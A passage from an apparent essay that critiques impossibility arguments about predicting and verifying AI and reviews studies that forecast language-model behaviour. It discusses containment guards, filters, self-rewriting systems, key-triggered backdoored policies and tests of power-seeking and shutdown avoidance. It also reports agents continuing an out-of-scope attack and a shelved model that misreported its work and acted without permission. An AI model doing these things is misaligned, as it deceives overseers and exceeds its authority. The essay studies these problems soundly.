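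Later in the essay, Wolfram asks whether anyone could prove a theorem that an AI will never do anything "crazy". He says irreducibility prevents this for any realistic, nontrivial definition of "crazy", but he gives no argument for that claim, and it is false for some definitions. Suppose "crazy" means paying out money without a second person's approval. A bank can enforce that rule in its payment software, and can prove that the software works without analysing the AI. Proving that an AI never gives harmful advice is much harder, mainly because nobody has defined harm precisely enough to prove anything about it. Wolfram discusses that difficulty too, but it would remain even if the AI were perfectly predictable.

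Another of his examples depends on missing information. He asks what an AI would do in an earthquake unlike any seen before, and answers that we basically won't know until it happens. Without a description of the earthquake, nobody could forecast how even a very simple AI would respond. Anyone who can describe it in advance can feed the description to the AI and see what it does.

### Agents that reason at length and run code

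Wolfram also grants that a single pass through a neural network is too "shallow" to be irreducible. The data go through a fixed number of layers, so there is no long computation to skip. He notes that ChatGPT feeds its own text back into the network, and he suspects that this makes it, or a larger version of it, universal in a formal sense. But he thinks that in practice it almost always does shallow computation.

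This was reasonable in March 2023 but fits the agents of 2026 poorly. Each pass through the network is as shallow as before, but an agent can write many thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts, and each token takes another pass that depends on the earlier ones. It can also write a program, run it on an ordinary computer and act on the result. Suppose a user gives an agent a row of 0s and 1s and asks it to run Rule 30 for a million steps, then send one email if the centre cell is 1 and a different email if it is 0. Nobody knows a much faster way to predict which email the agent will send than to do the same computation.

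So his concession no longer covers the whole system. His original argument still fails, though, because being able to run an irreducible computation doesn't make everything an agent does irreducible. Most tasks don't depend on a distant cell of Rule 30. Even in this example, restricting the software to those two emails would guarantee that the agent sends no others.

A shallow computation can also be hard to verify. Anyone with a copy of a network can predict its output for a known input by running it once, but a guarantee has to cover every input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Shallowness therefore helps much more with predicting a single output than with guaranteeing a property of all outputs.

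### "Without actually running" the program

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties "without actually running said algorithm". They add that there are fundamental limits to verifying that a given program will always behave as desired unless we run it and observe what it does.

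Turing and Church proved that no single method can answer certain questions correctly in every case. Their results don't prevent anyone from verifying a particular piece of code, so they don't show that AI behaviour cannot in principle be predicted or verified. The claim that the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it concerns computational irreducibility, a different idea.

Running a program is also a poor way to verify that it will *always* do something, because a program that hasn't stopped may still fail to do it later. Reading the code can sometimes verify this, as with the program that prints "left" and "right".

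Yampolskiy himself puts three results next to each other in one paragraph and joins them with the word "similarly". They are Rice's theorem, Wolfram's irreducibility, and Moore's work on physical systems that behave like Turing machines. They differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Rice's theorem | Irreducibility | Moore's particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All programs | One process at a time | One idealised system, from every starting point |
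| Question | Does the program compute a function with a given property? | What is the exact state at step t? | Does the particle ever enter a given region? |
| Time span | Unlimited | Finite | Unlimited |
| What the forecaster knows | The whole program | The rule and the starting state | The exact position |
| Status | Proved | Unproved for Rules 30 and 110 | Proved |

Moore's result requires a universal Turing machine and exact positions. Yampolskiy infers from Moore's work that any physical system that can be mapped onto a Turing machine is unpredictable. A Turing machine that writes 010101 forever is a counterexample, because a system that imitates it is perfectly predictable.

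Yampolskiy defines unpredictability more precisely, as the inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions precisely and consistently. He also has a separate proof about systems smarter than the person predicting them. He allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and he cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on coarse-graining. Yet he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion again moves from predicting specific actions to verifying a property, but a system can be safe without anyone knowing what it will do next.

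### Containing a superintelligence

Rahwan and Cebrian had already made a fuller argument with four colleagues in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which a journal published in 2021. It is a version of the halting problem. Take any program T that is harmless in itself, and build this program from it:

```
run T
when T stops, do something harmful
```

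For any program T, one can write a new program that does harm exactly when T halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it would do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof is correct, and it holds even for a checker that can read the whole program. It covers all programs, with no limit on how long they run.

To apply the result, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine can run. They conclude that strict containment would require simulating that program, which is infeasible. But universality describes what a machine could do with a suitable program. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet a laptop that runs only a calculator is easy to contain. If strangers may give the superintelligence any program to run,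 no algorithm can correctly sort all those programs into harmful and harmless ones. The theorem may not apply if the designers restrict what the system runs.

The argument also assumes that containment requires perfect judgement. Undecidability rules out a guard that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one through, but not one that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones too. For example, a guard could give the system mathematical statements to prove, check each proof with a small program and pass on only the word "proved". The guard would not need to determine what the system was doing. Such a guard would make a superintelligence much less useful, and it would fail if the system found another way out, such as a flaw in the hardware. These are serious problems, but they do not follow from the halting problem.

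### From universality to inevitable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further and argue that misalignment is inevitable. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Their main argument has five steps:

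1. An AGI must be computationally universal.
2. By Gödel's theorem, any formal framework expressive enough for such a system leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. The AGI will come across such statements and have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
4. Any system of constraints placed on the AGI is incomplete in the same way.
5. So full alignment is impossible.

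Gödel's theorem shows that some statements are unprovable, but it doesn't imply that "this AI never does X" is one of them. Trying to prove an unprovable statement doesn't make a system unpredictable either. For example, a theorem-proving program with a one-hour time limit will predictably print "don't know" and move on if it finds no proof in that time.

The last step is invalid because a statement that nobody can prove isn't necessarily false. Step 2 is about statements that are true but unprovable, so if "this AI is aligned" were one of them, the AI would be aligned.

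Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also give a proof based on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, they describe an AI agent that simulates it, and the agent's outputs settle if the machine halts and keep changing if it doesn't. No algorithm can therefore tell, for every such agent, whether its outputs will settle. They apply this result "by extension" to any agent based on a language model, and conclude that AI behaviour is unpredictable, irreducible and uncontrollable. But an agent that has to stop after 1,000 steps and then repeats its last output will certainly settle. Settling is also different from being aligned, since an agent can settle on a harmful answer or keep varying harmless ones.

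They conclude that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI, yet in practice they propose steering AIs by having a variety of agents compete with and influence one another. Their experiments don't support the impossibility claim either. When models debated ethical questions, the commercial ones mostly kept to cautious positions despite a human who tried to provoke them, while open models changed their positions more often under pressure from two provocative models. Someone who knew this could make useful statistical forecasts about the next debate.

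### Hard to check or impossible to check

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) distinguishes classes of questions that are undecidable from those that are decidable but intractable, and uses "unverifiability" to cover both. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, verify any one fixed, finite system.

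On this account, undecidability returns when a guarantee has to cover every possible finite configuration of hardware. The argument uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". He showed that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence in this logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The theorem can be proved by writing a sentence that describes a Turing machine's run from its starting tape to a halt. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts.

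Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a single method that works for all cases. A particular guarantee may still be easy to prove for every finite configuration at once. For example, the "left" and "right" program prints no other word, however much memory the computer has.

For one fixed system, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so a complete search is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. The paper supports this with a theorem about chess on N × N boards, but the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with board size and doesn't directly apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Even if exhaustive search is slow, other methods may not be.

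Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, puts the argument from cost in terms of the class coNP. Take any logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false. Build an AI policy, meaning a rule that takes inputs to outputs, as follows:

```
read a value for each variable
if the formula is true for these values:
    do something harmless
else:
    do something harmful
```

The policy is safe for every input exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables, as "a or not a" is. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can verify all such policies in polynomial time.

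This is the same question as whether a program ever outputs 7 on an n-bit input, and the proof is sound. But Yao also says that the difficulty "isn't about finding a clever shortcut" and that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem supports these claims only for the worst cases, and only if P ≠ NP. It doesn't show how many of the policies people want to use are worst cases.

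Yao anticipates this objection and replies that a highly capable AI searches for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. But Yao confuses inputs on which a program fails with programs that are hard to verify. If an AI tends to bring about the rare situations in which it fails, we have more reason to want a proof that covers every input. That doesn't make the proof harder to find, because the difficulty of finding it depends on how the program is built.

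The reply is stronger when someone, possibly another AI, deliberately builds a program that is hard to check. Yao describes a policy that turns harmful only in response to a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the harmful behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A checker can still protect its users from such a policy by rejecting everything it cannot verify.

Yao also argues that tolerating a small failure rate wouldn't help. The theorem for this case covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest possible failure rate above zero, so a policy can meet them only by never failing. If a policy takes n-bit inputs that are all equally likely, that lowest rate is 2⁻ⁿ, which means failing on a single input.

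Yao nevertheless claims that a tolerance of one failure in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because Yao's threshold shrinks as systems become more complex. With 30-bit inputs, 2⁻ⁿ is about one in a billion, but with 100-bit inputs it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which puts a tolerance of one in a billion far above the intractable range.

If a failure rate of one in a billion is tolerable, random testing becomes an alternative to proof. About three billion independent trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are. The trials have to resemble the situations the system will meet, which is hard to ensure if the system changes the world around it. One in a billion may also be too high, since Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second would fail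 about every 11.6 days at that rate.

Großmann draws a narrower conclusion from results of this kind, including Yao's. These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify, but they make it unlikely that a general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended conditions. The theorems support this conclusion. The paper's title makes a much broader claim, but the other arguments for it don't depend on computability. For example, Großmann argues that people disagree about values and that systems which behave well individually can do harm together, both of which would be true even if programs were easy to verify.

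### Choosing which programs to build

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stress that this limit concerns arbitrary AIs, whereas designers choose which programs to build. Designers can start with a few components proved to have some property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. Every program built this way is proved to have that property, and there are infinitely many such programs.

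Melo and colleagues also recommend building AI systems that always halt. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its inputs have L bits, one could check all 2ᴸ of them, so its alignment is decidable if alignment is defined as a test a computer can run on each output. For a prompt of 1,000 characters with eight bits each, that is about 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is intractable. They add that running a language model in a loop, as agents do, removes the guarantee that it will halt. The guarantee can be restored with a step counter that forces the loop to end.

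Halting by itself is not enough. Take any Turing machine T that prints nothing, and consider this program:

```
read a whole number n
run T for n steps
if T has halted by then, print 7
```

The program halts for every n, but it prints 7 for some n exactly when T halts, so no algorithm can determine for every T whether the program ever prints 7. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by also limiting the length of the input. Halting isn't necessary for verification either, since the "left" and "right" program can be verified even though it runs for ever.

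The least demanding proposal from Melo and colleagues is a filter, in which a judging program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output that gets through satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they consider defining the judge the main difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that results from a series of individually acceptable outputs.

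Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. The proof rules out an efficient filter that works for every model. Because these models were specially constructed, it doesn't show how well filters can work for the models people use.

Few people dispute that restricted design is possible, and Yao lists limiting the power of AI systems as one of three ways forward. The dispute is about how much less useful the restricted systems would be. Developers of today's large models choose a design and training data, and training then sets billions of weights that nobody picked individually, so the models are not assembled from proven components. The parts that are easiest to verify are therefore usually outside the network, such as a filter, a step counter or the software that controls which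 files an agent can open.

Those outer parts have to withstand the system inside them. Großmann mentions a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents continued an attack on outside infrastructure after one of them had written that it was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it. A proof that an agent cannot do this has to cover every route by which it could act.

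### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that even if the first version of an AI has been verified, the AI may rewrite itself, and the guarantee must then cover any later versions.

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes each program to its successor, and applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program is safe if and only if its successor is safe". If the rule meets certain conditions, no algorithm can determine which programs have this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if we know the present one is, and that permanent certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

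The paper's own example contradicts the conclusion about the next version. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The rule replaces every program with one that can give an answer only for the input 0, so the successor is never safe. So if we know that the present version is safe, we also know that the next one won't be. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because it is undecidable which programs are safe in the first place.

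A different example repairs the argument. Suppose that "safe" means never printing 7, and take any program T that prints nothing:

```
version 1:  print "ready", then install version 2
version 2:  run T, and print 7 if T stops
```

Suppose version 1 of a program is obviously safe and installs version 2, which is safe exactly when a Turing machine T never halts. No algorithm can determine for every T whether version 2 is safe, because it would then solve the halting problem. This limit applies to anyone who verifies a system once and then lets it install updates without restriction.

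The claim that permanent certification is impossible still fails. Suppose the print instructions of the "left" and "right" program are in memory that the system cannot change, but the system can rewrite the calculation that chooses between them. It can rewrite that calculation forever, and every version will print only those two words. This is a proof by invariant, with each update as a step.

A more flexible scheme allows any update that comes with a proof that the new version has the required property and will accept the next update only with the same kind of proof. A small, fixed program checks the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may no longer apply if the permitted changes are restricted, though this would somewhat limit self-improvement, but objects to the proof requirement because nothing guarantees in general that re-certification will be correct. But if the checker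 accepts only valid proofs, and the proofs start from true assumptions, its only errors will be rejections of safe updates. For example, it would reject version 2 above if T never halts but nobody can prove it.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AGI supervise another cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor that can fully audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a real difficulty if the supervisor has to judge the system without help. It is much less of a difficulty if the supervised system has to supply proofs, because a proof checker can be small enough for people to verify once.

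Another theorem in the paper covers checkers that test a program on a limited set of inputs and approve whatever passes. For any such checker, there is a changing system that it approves at every stage, although every version misbehaves on some untested input. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The paper goes too far in claiming that every verifier that finishes in finite time has this limitation, since a verifier can also read the program's code.

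### The argument that survives

One argument remains after these corrections, and it doesn't depend on irreducibility or on any assumption about superintelligence:

1. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a specified thing. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can do this even for programs that finish quickly and take inputs of limited length.
2. Some developers may accept whatever program comes out of training, or whatever update an AI writes for itself.
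3. These developers have no general method that is sure to verify every program they get. Any method that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe ones.

The undecidable part of the first premise assumes unlimited memory, so for real computers the obstacle is the amount of computation needed. The argument also assumes that the developers want certainty about every input. It applies even if they can read the whole program, so it would still apply if they had better tools for looking inside neural networks, although such tools might make many more programs verifiable in practice.

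Developers can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second premise and using only programs that come with a proof. No theorem determines how much of a burden that would be. The burden would be small if a small verified program around the network could enforce the properties people care about most, but it could be very large if the proof had to describe the network itself. Jones's proofs described the network itself for a small language model, but they covered very few starting states.

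## Predicting a system more capable than its predictor

One argument against predicting advanced AI is that anyone who could predict every decision of a smarter agent would have to be as smart as that agent. This argument does not depend on any of the four obstacles, so it would apply even to a system that always halts, runs quickly, starts from a known state and has a computational shortcut.

### Yampolskiy's proof and Vinge's principle

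Besides appealing to Rice's theorem and irreducibility, Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
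4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

According to Yampolskiy, this holds even if people know the system's ultimate goals.

The idea goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted all its moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves.

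Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, Arbital's version requires that perfect play be out of reach and that the predictor work without a machine's help.

### What the proof leaves possible

Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can easily predict its next decision by running the copy on the same input first. If we count a person with the copy as being as smart as the program, then people can become as smart as any system they can copy, and there is no contradiction. If we don't, then step 3 is false, because the person can make the same decisions without being as smart. Either way, the proof applies only to people who predict by their own thinking.

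A reader commenting on Arbital's page asks whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. A person could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so someone working through one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

Running a copy has practical limits too. The copy needs the same input as the original, and nobody knows in advance everything an agent will encounter in the outside world. If the agent might do harm, the copy also has to run in isolation, where its surroundings will differ from the original's.

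The proof also sets no limit on how accurate statistical forecasts can get. Even if nobody can predict all of a system's decisions, somebody may be able to predict 999 out of 1,000. In chess, for example, a player in check sometimes has only one legal move, and a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will make it.

In simple games, a smarter player may have no advantage. People know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can outplay them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays the game, but focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

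People can often recognise a good decision that they couldn't have found themselves. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633, but most could check the answer 89 × 97 with a pencil. People could therefore approve or reject some of a superintelligence's proposals without being able to predict them, if the proposals came with something people could check.

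Some decisions are hard to judge even after someone has proposed them. A chess move that pays off 20 moves later can look like a blunder to a weaker player. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's term for the extreme case, "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which a system can win by means that people wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. This is an additional claim about a particular domain and doesn't follow from the proof.

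### Knowing the result but not the moves

We can be unsure of every move a chess engine will make and still be almost certain it will win. Arbital's term for this is *Vingean uncertainty*, in which greater confidence in an agent's ability makes us less sure of its actions and more sure of their outcome.

Deep Blue won the 1997 match by only 3.5 to 2.5, so today's much stronger engines are a better example. By the Elo formula, which converts chess ratings into expected results, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score 99%. The gap between a leading engine and an ordinary club player is much larger than that.

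Suppose a game has ten critical positions. In each, the engine has two plausible moves, one that wins and one that loses, and an onlooker who can't tell which is which has to give each a 50% chance. But if the onlooker knows that the engine can always tell them apart, they can predict that it will win without knowing any of the ten moves.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws its moves at random from an onlooker's probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. In the ten-position game, RandomBlue would find all the winning moves only once in 1,024 games. The onlooker makes the same forecast of the next move for both players but expects very different results.

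A move by RandomBlue that the onlooker thought unlikely is probably a mistake, but a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than the onlooker realised. Deep Blue plays a move only after rating it above all the others.

Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games, which justified their belief that it would try to win. An AI that designs a more capable successor would have to approve the design in a similar way, without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

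### When confidence about outcomes helps

Confidence that a capable system will achieve its goal is reassuring only if we know the goal and the goal is good. If a programmer accidentally reversed a sign so that a chess engine preferred losing positions, a better search would make it lose more reliably.

Knowing a system's goal lets us predict only the outcomes that are part of the goal. Someone who is certain that a chess engine will win still can't tell whether it will sacrifice its queen. This doesn't matter in chess, but it would matter if the queen stood for something people wanted to keep. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe.

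Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of language models instead train a network and have to infer its goal, partly from what it does. Arbital suggests that if there is a compact description of what an agent's past actions achieved, we might take that to be its goal and expect its future actions to achieve the same thing. But several goals can fit the same record. An agent that has always reported its work honestly may be aiming at honesty or at the approval of people who check the reports, and the two goals lead to different behaviour when nobody checks.

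Some forecasts don't require knowing a system's goal. Arbital gives the example of finding an alien machine that gathers and distributes energy efficiently. We could conclude that somebody designed it for a purpose, even if we couldn't tell what the purpose was. These forecasts are more useful as warnings than as reassurance, because an agent could use energy or money for almost any goal. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion to use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Those exclusions apply whatever a system's goal is, but they leave most harmful outcomes possible.

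### Forecasts that the system can read

A system doesn't have to be intelligent to defeat a forecast, if someone shows it the forecast before it acts:

```
read the forecast
if the forecast is "left":
    print "right"
else:
    print "left"
```

Nobody can show this program a correct forecast of what it will print, because it does the opposite of the forecast it is shown, just as `contrary` does the opposite of what a halting checker predicts. But a forecaster who keeps the real forecast hidden can be right every time. For example, the forecaster can seal the word "right" in an envelope and show the program the word "left", which makes it print "right".

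A forecast that the system reads has to remain true after the system has reacted to it. This is sometimes possible, especially if the forecast is a probability. Suppose an agent cuts corners 80% of the time when it reads a forecast of 0%, and 20% of the time when it reads a forecast of 100%, with its behaviour changing steadily in between:

```
actual rate = 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast
```

A forecast of 50% then comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. There is at least one accurate forecast whenever the actual rate varies continuously with the forecast. The left–right program has no accurate forecast, because its output jumps from one word to the other.

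Hiding a forecast doesn't help if the system can work it out. An agent with a copy of the forecaster's method and data could calculate the forecast and do the opposite, and a more capable agent might guess it without a copy. But most systems have no reason to contradict a forecast. A chess engine, for example, will still try to win if it is given a forecast that it will win.

### Training a model to forecast another

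Several recent studies have measured how well researchers can forecast the behaviour of language models. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Given one run of such a model, they wanted to forecast two things:

- how likely the model is to give the same answer if it runs again on the same prompt; and
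- how much less likely that answer becomes if someone removes a particular part of the prompt.

Levy and colleagues measured the true values by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. They trained the forecaster, which started as a copy of the model, to estimate these values from a single run, including the written reasoning. The prompts came from three sets of problems on fact-checking, logical deduction and school mathematics.

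They compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs but had no special training. These are the rank correlations between forecast and measured values for one of the models they studied, Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship:

| Forecaster | Same answer again | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.74 | 0.65 |
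| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The trained copy also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are far more capable than a model with 2 billion parameters, but they predicted it less well than its trained copy did. This suggests that being smarter than a system is not enough to predict it well, and that experience with that particular system can matter more. The study didn't test whether a weak forecaster can predict a much stronger model.

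The forecasts were much worse on unfamiliar problems. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three sets and tested them on the third. Forecasts of whether the model would repeat its answer had correlations of only 0.24, 0.005 and 0.12. Up to about 600 steps of further training on the third set raised these to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. Forecasts about removing part of the prompt did better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 before the extra training.

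### Asking a model about itself

Asking the model what it would do takes less work. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this method with nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to users. It covered twelve models, counting three of the most advanced twice because they were tested both with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measures how often a model does something in different conditions. One of them, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates, then calculated how well the predictions matched the differences between conditions:

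| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
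| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models showed almost no special knowledge of their own tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured results from other conditions, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, but a separate model given the same results reached 0.28. More advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour. When predicting from a description, they gave rates of harmful behaviour that were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would never do something is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

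Predicting a new model's behaviour from that of other models worked best on average, but this method can't predict what is unusual about the new model. On one test of whether agents follow a company's policies, where models differed greatly, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was −0.09.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some of the models' predictions about themselves but also changed their behaviour, so each model's predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. This resembles the problem with disclosed forecasts, although the models learned from past results and didn't read a forecast before acting.

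### Predicting choices from beliefs

Forecasts of a model's behavior can be much better when the forecaster knows the model's probability estimates. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

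They then tested whether a single number z, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For decisions where the prompt implies a threshold t, above which the model should act, one version of their formula is:

```
logit(probability of acting) = a + b × (logit(z) − logit(t))
```

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are constants fitted to the model's answers. Suppose a bet gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third, so t is 1/3. If a is 0 and b is 4, a model with a belief of 60% takes the bet about 99% of the time, and one with a belief of 30% takes it about 35%.

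Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less predictable. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate even for an area and a way of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula.

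More capable models were easier to predict here. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because the forecaster learns the model's belief from its other answers about the same case, so the model has already made the medical judgment. The forecaster doesn't need to know any medicine to predict that a model that rates kidney disease as likely will recommend a test. Predicting the model's belief about a new patient is a different problem. Even for one case, the belief can vary between runs. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in the stated probability depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

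Every decision was a single choice about a yes-or-no fact, so the study doesn't show that the method would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that appear only at the larger scale. A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have some small probability p of producing a harmful one, so they measured p for each test prompt and looked at how the highest value grew as the number of prompts increased.

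They found that −ln p for the riskiest prompt tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. With invented numbers, the pattern might look like this:

| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p for the riskiest prompt | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| p for the riskiest prompt | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could see that −ln p halves between the first two columns and use that trend to forecast the other two. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a test.

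The main experiment used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely a model was to give instructions for making dangerous substances when given the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts asking for them. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

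The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. But these misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere when given different instructions about their role. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and they may act differently when they have real tools.

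### Rare failures and unfamiliar settings

Jones and colleagues forecast at most about 1,000 times beyond the size of their tests. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the trend by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it continues that far. The method also can't detect a failure that has no milder versions, such as one that only a secret phrase triggers.

The study by Levy and colleagues is even less informative about rare failures. They ran each prompt ten times, so they would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

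New settings are a separate problem. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and simulated deployment prompts from the same source, but real users may adapt their prompts to the model or find new uses for it. Blandfort and Pawar measured models' behaviour in newly written scenarios that matched the descriptions of their evaluations, and found an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the evaluations. Apparently, a test can resemble a situation in its description and still poorly predict what a model will do in that situation.

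### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing can nevertheless reveal bad conduct before a model reaches the public. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas:

- It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
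- It pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI could discover this by running the model and comparing what it did with what it reported. That is much easier than predicting the model's individual decisions in advance, and it didn't require OpenAI to be better than the model at its tasks.

The case also shows why forecasts based on earlier models can fail. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's previous models at completing difficult tasks without help, but its conduct was worse than its predecessor's. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before the company continues its most advanced training runs. OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that these arguments are hard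 to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

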